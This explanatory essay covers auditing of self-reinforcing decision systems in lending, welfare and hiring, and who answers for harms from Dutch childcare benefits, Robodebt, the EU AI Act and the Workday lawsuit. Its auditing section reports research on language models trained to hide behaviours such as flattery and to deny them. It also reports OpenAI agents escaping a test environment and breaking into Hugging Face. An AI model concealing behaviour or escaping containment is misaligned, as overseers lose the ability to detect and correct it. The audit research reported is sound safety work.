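Suppose a lender approves 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 95 of those 100 repay. The share of all applicants who would have repaid if approved could be as low as 9.5%, if none of the 900 rejected applicants would have repaid, or as high as 99.5%, if all of them would have. The lender's records are consistent with any figure in that range. More records of the same kind don't help, because a lender that approved 10,000 of 100,000 applicants and saw 9,500 repay would have the same range.

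This is the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal treatment in machine learning to 2017, but by 1983 medical researchers were studying a close relative, verification bias, which arises when doctors order a definitive test for only some patients. Courts have the problem too. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come to court.

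An auditor can narrow a range to a single estimate by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that the recorded features account for any link between who was selected and how they turned out, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. Loan officers who act on impressions they don't write down can break the first assumption, and a strict cutoff breaks the second.

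### Lending to rejected applicants at random

The lender could instead approve 50 of the 900 rejected applicants at random. If 40 of the 50 repay, that suggests 80% of the 900, or 720 people, would have repaid. Adding the 95 approved applicants who repaid gives 815 out of 1,000, an estimated repayment rate of 81.5%.

Fifty loans are a small sample, though. The 95% confidence interval for the rejected group's repayment rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so the rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere between about 70% and 89%. Halving that interval would take about 200 random loans. Detecting bias takes even more loans, because the auditor has to compare groups. With 25 random loans in each of two groups, a difference in repayment of less than about 22 percentage points could easily be chance.

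Random approvals can also be expensive. Using the bank's earlier figures of $100 earned on a repaid loan and $900 lost on a default, the 50 random loans lose $5,000, which equals the lender's entire profit on the 100 ordinary loans. The lender breaks even when 90% of loans are repaid, so rejecting a group that repays 80% of the time makes commercial sense. The auditor can learn from the experiment how many reliable borrowers the policy excludes, but not whether excluding them is fair.

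Borrowers are affected too. In the example, 40 people get credit they would otherwise have been refused, and ten default. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) studied a real experiment of this kind at a South African lender whose standard loan cost 11.75% a month. Its computer randomly instructed loan officers to approve some applicants they had just rejected as marginal. Innovations for Poverty Action puts the sample at 787 people.

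Six to twelve months later, applicants in the group selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry, though they also reported more stress. The loans appear to have been profitable, but a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research centre, notes that they made much less than loans to more creditworthy applicants. The lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part in the decision, so they couldn't agree or object to it. The experiment left out anyone the officers considered a terrible risk, so it can't show how those people would have fared.

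The loan officers, who had financial reasons to avoid risk, approved only 53% of the applications they were instructed to approve. At that rate, the lender in the example would have to select about 94 people to make 50 loans, and its officers would decide which 50. If they picked the safest, the 80% estimate would be too high.

Instead of using a lottery, auditors can look at how rejected applicants handled other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) tracked those repayments through credit reports, and more than 90% of all applicants in its sample had at least one loan product on file. But a person who repays a small card balance may still default on a large loan, and the reports only show repayment of debts that another lender approved.

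Statistical guesses about whether rejected applicants would have repaid are a weaker substitute. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check such guesses against loans that a lender had approved at random. Training on these guesses improved credit-scoring models only modestly. Correcting the lender's evaluation of its models was more useful, because testing only on accepted applicants had made the models look better than they were.

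### Outcomes that the decision changed

Approving some cases at random fills in missing outcomes, but recorded outcomes can also mislead. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a separate problem, because each outcome is observed under only one of the possible decisions.

Suppose the lender predicts that 100 borrowers each have a 30% risk of default and charges them a higher interest rate, and 30 default. As in the hospital examples, the prediction looks perfect, even though only 15 would have defaulted at the ordinary rate.

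To find the other 15, the auditor needs the lender to offer the ordinary rate to some flagged borrowers at random. This is easier to defend than random lending, since nobody pays more than they otherwise would. But with 50 borrowers at each rate, even a 15-point difference in defaults would be only borderline statistically significant, so a small lender might need several years of data.

### The version that is no longer in use

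Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine learning model to decide which parents to investigate when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. The agency refused to release data about the model, but journalists got a dataset from the agency's supervisory authority. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes their findings from 6,129 investigations in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of these, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random.

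The random cases served the same purpose as random loans. They showed that women made no more mistakes in their claims than men, yet the model was over 1.5 times as likely to select women. Lighthouse Reports also ran the data through a fairness check that the agency designed later, and the model passed. The check's first step was so lenient that it would have allowed a model to select nearly four times as many women as men.

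When the journalists published in November 2024, their data was seven years old. The following June, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. According to IMY's decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), the welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI rules.

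Withdrawing the model protected future claimants from it, but also left nobody outside the agency able to tell whether or how the bias of 2017 changed over the next eight years.

Frequent retraining also makes a closed loop hard to audit. If a bank retrains its model every month and an audit takes six months, the findings describe a model that is six versions old. And if the bank keeps only its latest model, the auditor can't compare successive versions to estimate how strong the feedback is.

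### Amsterdam's corrected model

Amsterdam was more careful than most cities with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city gave journalists the model's code and documentation, and ran their tests on data it couldn't legally share. Lighthouse Reports used the results to follow the model from development into use.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and had experts check the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. The city then reweighted the training data, which removed most of the gap. In the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city listed its bias analysis as one of the advantages of the coming pilot.

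The pilot ran from June to August 2023, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city abandoned the project that November.

A feedback loop probably didn't cause this, because the pilot lasted only three months and Lighthouse Reports describes no retraining during it. The cause is unclear. The model screened every incoming application during the pilot, so the city had no applications screened by caseworkers for comparison and couldn't tell how the old process would have treated the same applicants.

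A feedback loop can make a fair system unfair. Pagan and colleagues note that fairness corrections often work at first but fail after several rounds of decisions, sometimes leaving a wider gap than before. Suppose a lender lowers its cutoff for one group to equalise approval rates, and the extra borrowers each have an 80% chance of repaying. If a repaid loan adds 10 points to a credit score and a default takes off 50, their scores fall by 2 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2). An audit on the first day would show equal approval rates, but a few years later more of that group would be below the cutoff.

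### What an audit of a loop needs

A one-time bias test needs a model, some cases and a measure of fairness. To audit a loop, someone has to start keeping additional evidence before the audit begins:

| Evidence | Use |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of the model and its cutoffs | Connects each decision to the version that made it |
| The reason for collecting each record | Separates random approvals from ordinary ones and from staff overrides |
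| Each case's probability of selection | Lets the auditor weight the records to represent everyone |
| A group the system does not influence | Indicates what would have happened without the system |
| Repeated measurements | Show whether a gap is growing |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists several related items that AI companies could give auditors, such as the versions actually in use, histories of saved models and reports from earlier audits.

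The 81.5% estimate depends on knowing each applicant's chance of selection. Each rejected applicant had a 50 in 900 chance of a random loan, so each random loan represents 18 rejected applicants, and the estimated number of repayments is 95 + 40 × 18 = 815. If the lender had not recorded which loans were random, the auditor would see 135 repayments on 150 loans and might report a rate of 90%. Kozodoi and colleagues add that the correction is still possible if a lender changes its scoring model over time, provided it documents every change and the whole approval policy is known.

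An unaffected group and repeated measurement work best together. Suppose a bank randomly assigns some branches to use a model and leaves the decisions to loan officers in the rest. An auditor measures the gap in approval rates between two groups of applicants each year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches with the model | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| Branches without it | 5 points | 6 points | 7 points |

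An auditor who tested only in year 3 would find a gap of 9 points and might attribute all of it to the model. The comparison suggests that the gap would have reached 7 points without the model and that the model added 2. Because the difference grew from year to year, a feedback loop is a plausible cause, but the figures could be the same if the model simply fitted each new year's applicants less well. The bank could test this by using the first version of the model, without retraining, in a few more branches. It would also have to keep the branches' records separate, or the model would learn from the group meant to be unaffected.

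The auditor must also use the same measure of bias in every round. Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which suggests a bias against non-Dutch people. But of the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had been flagged wrongly, which suggests the reverse. An auditor who switched measures between rounds could report a change that never happened.

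### How much access auditors get

Auditors with black-box access can only submit cases and see the outputs. White-box access lets them examine a model's internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access to data, code, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it gives direct evidence about the system. Outside researchers often have only black-box access, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), while a company's own staff may see everything.

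For a feedback loop, the levels compare roughly like this:

| Access | What an auditor can detect | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Unequal treatment by the current version | How its training data arose, and how earlier versions behaved |
| Data and logs | Gaps that grow from version to version, and cases with no recorded outcome | Whether the owner altered or left out records |
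| The model and its developers | Faults in code, undocumented overrides, and how old versions would decide new cases | What would have happened without the system, unless someone kept a comparison group |

An auditor who has data can still get a simple question wrong. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models whose disparities were already known. One model predicted reoffending among people on parole in Georgia and labelled Black people as likely reoffenders more often than white people, by about 7 percentage points. Over 10% of the simulated audits with 1,000 records found a bias against white people instead, as did 25% of those with 500 records. Leaving out one important feature when querying the model could also mislead the auditor.

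Summary counts of right and wrong predictions for each group can be enough to answer this kind of question. Zaccour and colleagues found that such counts stayed reliable with random noise added to protect privacy, provided the sample was large enough. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to assess a fraud-detection model for childcare benefits, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But a summary for one period can't show a trend, and it can hide disparities between positions or branches.

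### Testing the auditors

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what the networks could see. More data did the most to improve their estimates of the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions. With large enough auditing networks, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3.

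The results were different for detecting manipulation, where a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's output for another person. Auditors who saw only the model's final answers did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Access to internals raised the AUC to about 0.69 on average. Under Amsterdam's arrangement, the journalists also had to trust that the city's figures were genuine. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results, including the way it had split its data for training and testing.

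Goyal and colleagues also trained auditors to recognise lies by four language models. With full access and the most data, the auditors' average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 for other kinds. For some kinds, more access made detection worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to the training examples. An audit tool that detects earlier faults may therefore miss new ones that a loop has created since.

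*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could find faults planted in language models. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

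With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by using another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. This tool needed no access to the target's internals. Tools that did use internals helped somewhat on the easiest models but slightly reduced success on the models trained most strongly not to confess. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all tools.

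This doesn't contradict the manipulation result, because the tasks were different. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often used good tools badly or misread the results. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might do better. Every target had a planted fault, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a model that had none.

People investigating real incidents may not get the access that these experiments provide. After OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and that they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from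 their report, much as Anthropic did with METR's.

In both the neural-network tests and AuditBench, the faults were set before the audits began, so neither study tested whether an auditor could find a fault that grows as a system learns from its own decisions. Researchers could test this by simulating a lender with a known feedback loop, giving some auditors a single version of the lender's system and others several years of versions and logs, and comparing what they find.

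## Who answers for a decision made by a changing system

An audit can show that a system treated people unfairly without settling who has to put it right. A bank may blame the company that sold it the model, and that company may reply that the bank set the cutoff. If the bank has since retrained the model, both can add that nobody wrote the rule that caused the harm.

### Too many people to blame

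*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) describes four barriers to accountability. One is the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, each may have done or known too little to deserve the blame. The others are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the same four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

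A feedback loop increases the number of people who shape a decision. Suppose a vendor builds a lending model and a bank's risk committee approves the first version. Branch staff override some of its decisions, and the overrides go into the training data. Engineers retrain the model every month and check that its accuracy hasn't fallen. Everyone involved may have done their job competently, yet the ninth version turns down a borrower because earlier versions rejected most people like her, which left few repayments on record.

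### Nobody in control

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that it would be wrong to hold them responsible for a machine that learns in use, because neither can predict its future behaviour, even in principle. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap. His argument applies even if one engineer builds and runs the whole system.

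Critics reply that designers, companies and officials remain responsible because they chose to use the system, chose to let it keep learning and could have switched it off. This is a good reply for feedback loops because people can often foresee the kind of failure even when they can't foresee the individual case. A bank knows that it will never see repayments from the people it turns down, even if it doesn't know whom the ninth version of its model will reject. Any police force that bought patrol software after 2017 could have read Ensign and colleagues' proof that using discovered crimes to direct patrols can produce a runaway loop.

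The reply works less well for junior staff. A clerk who sees a high risk score without reasons has little basis for overruling it, while the official who bought the system could have demanded reasons.

Accountability also differs from blame, which usually requires that someone knew or should have known of the problem. The law often imposes duties to explain, correct and compensate without proof of fault, for example on manufacturers of defective products. The EU's revised product liability directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. The directive covers injury and damaged property, but not an unfair refusal of a loan.

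So the responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias suggested. The problem of many hands is harder to dismiss, because a rejected borrower who is told that everyone remains responsible still doesn't know whom to contact.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk classification model to decide which claims its staff should check by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and found this discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful use of nationality data.

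Amnesty International's 2021 investigation describes the model as a self-learning algorithm that used past examples of correct and incorrect claims. It scored each new claim between 0 and 1, and staff examined the highest-scoring claims. The model gave the staff no reason for a score.

Whether such a model creates a feedback loop depends on how its developers treat unchecked claims. Suppose 10% of claims contain an error, whatever the applicant's nationality. Staff check 200 of 1,000 claims from non-Dutch parents and 100 of 1,000 from Dutch parents, and find 20 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If developers train the next model only on checked claims, the error rate in its training data is 10% for both groups. If they include unchecked claims and label them correct, the rate is 2% for non-Dutch parents and 1% for Dutch parents, so nationality seems to double the risk. The next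 round of checks would then concentrate further on non-Dutch parents.

None of the main inquiries measured whether retraining made the selection more unequal over time, so the Dutch case is weak evidence of a runaway loop, though it is good evidence that a model that learned was discriminatory.

Most of the damage happened after a claim was selected. If parents couldn't document their whole contribution to the childcare bill, the tax authority demanded the entire year's allowance back. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for the last €200 of her own payments could owe the full €10,000. The authority also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of them on low incomes or with a migration background, and some lost their homes.

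Many of the best-known cases began with people's decisions rather than with a model. In one, investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped payments to the parents who used it, without first establishing whether each parent had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman described 232 such families in August 2017 and recommended compensation, which took years to arrive.

Parents who objected often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. The authority didn't say which document was missing, left objections unanswered for long periods, and released files with much of the text blacked out. The courts didn't help much either, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019.

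A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month, and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

### Robodebt, which learned nothing

A simple calculation caused a similar disaster in Australia. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared the fortnightly income reported by benefit recipients with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two seemed inconsistent, it divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

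A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. Her annual income would be 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would therefore attribute A$13,000 of undeclared earnings to the 13 fortnights in which she had claimed, and the government would demand some of her benefits back.

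She then had to prove the debt was wrong, perhaps with payslips from a job she had left years before. Under the earlier system, staff would usually have checked with the employer.

The government's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. A tribunal member ruled against the practice in several cases from 2017, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It gave up only in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court case. The court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal".

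| | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn from past cases? | Yes, but nobody measured the effect | No |
| Who had to prove the case? | Parents | Benefit recipients |
| Early warning | Ombudsman's report, 2017 | Tribunal rulings from 2017 |
| What the authority did next | Kept the repayment rule until 2019 | Kept averaging incomes until 2019 |

Robodebt shows that a government can do this much harm without any feedback loop. It also suggests that if the Dutch model had never changed, the tax authority would still have demanded back whole years of allowance over small errors, and parents would still have had to argue against files they couldn't read. With a fair repayment rule and a quick appeal, even a badly biased model would mostly have caused unnecessary checks. Those checks would still have been discriminatory, but they would have ruined far fewer people.

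Two cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed. The Dutch model mattered because it helped decide which families faced the repayment rule, and a loop could also have made matters worse without anyone noticing. But the institutions had enough evidence to stop both schemes two years earlier, and they could have understood it without knowing about machine learning.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

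Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to limit feedback loops. Any loops that remain must be "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures", according to the European Commission's page.

The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready:

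| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The rule in the last row could exempt a lot of software. A hiring model that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Much will depend on whether regulators count routine retraining as a design change, since a model can behave very differently after two years of new data without being redesigned.

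Article 15 covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, which clearly includes a model that updates itself. It less clearly covers a new model that a vendor trains each year on customers' records and sells as a new version, although the loop is the same. The Act's data-quality rules may fill this gap. A passage reproduced by AI Act Explorer contains a warning about bias in training data where outputs influence future inputs, and mentions historical data as a source.

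Developers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the 2026 changes kept the duty to have a monitoring system and plan, but replaced a compulsory template with guidance due by September 2027. Monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn, according to another passage on AI Act Explorer.

That passage also excludes sensitive operational data from police forces and other law enforcement bodies. The exclusion has an obvious purpose, but it could cover records of where officers went, which a developer needs to detect a patrol loop. Developers outside policing also depend on their customers for information. A bank's cutoff determines which loans go unobserved, and the company that built the model may never learn the cutoff.

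The amended Act makes some investigations easier. It allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also obtain a system's documentation through the market regulator, which must request it from the developer if needed.

### Approving changes in advance

American regulators have a different way to control medical software that changes. Under a 2022 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes at the same time as the device. The agency's guidance from December 2024 recommends that each plan contain:

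1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided every update catches at least as many strokes as before on a separate set of test scans. The company would not have to apply again before releasing an update that passed. The plan would not cover an update that failed or changed the device's purpose.

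This places a continuing duty on one named company. It also sets the standard for updates before anyone has a commercial reason to lower it, so later versions can't go on the market without meeting it.

The test data is the weak point. The FDA wants manufacturers to keep it separate from training data, but both sets can come from hospitals where doctors already act on the software's warnings. A sepsis model tested on those records could pass or fail because of the treatment it prompted. A plan for such a model would need some outcomes the model hadn't affected, such as those from a holdout set. This is less of a problem for a stroke detector, because a specialist can recheck the scan and the software can't have changed what it shows.

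### New York City's annual test

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, takes a narrower approach. An employer who uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found published audits from only 18.

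Some of the others may not have needed one. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether the rules apply to them, so an outsider can't tell a company that broke the law from one that was exempt. This is a poor test, given the earlier finding that reviewers mostly copy moderately biased recommendations. An employer could describe a score as one factor among many while its recruiters followed it nearly every time.

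Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective". The responsible city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

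The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Each violation can cost an employer up to $1,500 a day, but the fine is a weak incentive when employers don't expect to be caught. The city's own use of AI has a similar weakness. A later state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

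Even perfect enforcement wouldn't make this an audit of a loop. Comparing selection rates each year could show that a gap was growing, if employers kept the same method and left old results online, but it couldn't show why. It also requires no record of model versions.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The prohibition covers outcomes, so it still applies between audits and after a model changes.

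### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a human resources company. He got none of them, and some rejections came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. His case has become the main American test of whether a vendor is liable for automated hiring decisions.

Workday's legal defence is an example of the problem of many hands. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," the company said in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. It denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

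American civil rights law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley argue that Workday was an agent, because employers had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. The crucial step in the ruling, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026), was the judge's description of the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying each employer's criteria by rote. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected a separate theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates.

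An agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's proprietary rules. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if employers seldom use it. They can end the contract, turn features off, check the results and overrule individual recommendations. If Chang is right, the claim that customers remain in control partly weakens Workday's position, because it supports the argument that the company is their agent.

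The case has since grown:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The judge lets applicants join a nationwide age discrimination claim |
| June 2026 | She allows most claims under California law, and a claim that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment |
| July 2026 | She refuses Workday an immediate appeal on whether federal age law protects job applicants from unintentional discrimination |
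| November 2026 | Workday asks her to break up the age group and refuse a wider class action |

The June ruling matters for vendors that sell across the country. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that the judge found a sufficient link to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* adds that the state's law can therefore apply to applicants and employers elsewhere. Law360 reports that the judge said in a July decision that an early appeal would not advance the case.

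All these rulings concern whether the claims can proceed. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday was in fact an agent.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday argues that their situations are too different for a single case, because each customer sets up the software in its own way and most never used one of the three features in dispute. The judge has not yet ruled on the age group and will hear arguments about the wider class action in March 2027.

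Her decision could matter more than the agency question. The surviving claims mostly concern disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. Neither a rejected applicant nor a lawyer with only that applicant's file can see a difference in selection rates between groups. If the court splits the group up, its members could still sue separately, but each would need evidence about thousands of other applicants. Frequent retraining would strengthen the same defence, since a vendor could also argue that two applicants were assessed by different versions of the model.

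A claim of disparate impact helps people harmed by a loop because they don't have to prove the loop. The plaintiffs suing Workday allege that its tools rely on historical hiring data, as lawyers discuss in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If they showed that the tools caused an unlawful disparity, they could win without showing whether those data reflected the software's own earlier recommendations.

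For now, much of the enforcement has to come from private lawsuits. Chang notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that a presidential order that April told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The statutes didn't change, so people can still sue, but only if they suspect discrimination, and many applicants don't know that software screened them.

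### A duty that outlasts the version

These rules differ in whom they make responsible and for how long:

| Rule | Who has the duty | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | From design through use, once the rules apply |
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer | Through every planned update |
| New York City's law | The employer | One test a year |
| Illinois law | The employer | Whenever the employer uses AI |
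| *Mobley v. Workday* | Possibly the vendor as well | Whenever the tool screens people, but only if someone sues |

The EU and FDA rules come closest to giving one party a duty over a system's whole life. Only the EU rules mention feedback loops, and they let developers decide which measures are appropriate. Neither set of rules would have stopped the Dutch tax authority from demanding repayment of a full year's allowance over a missing receipt. Preventing that would have required a fair repayment rule and an official with the power to cancel the debt.

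Replacing a faulty model doesn't help the people it has already rejected. The EU's duty on feedback loops and the FDA's plans are meant to improve future outputs. Of the rules in the table, only those that let people bring discrimination claims offer a route to compensation for harm done by an earlier version.
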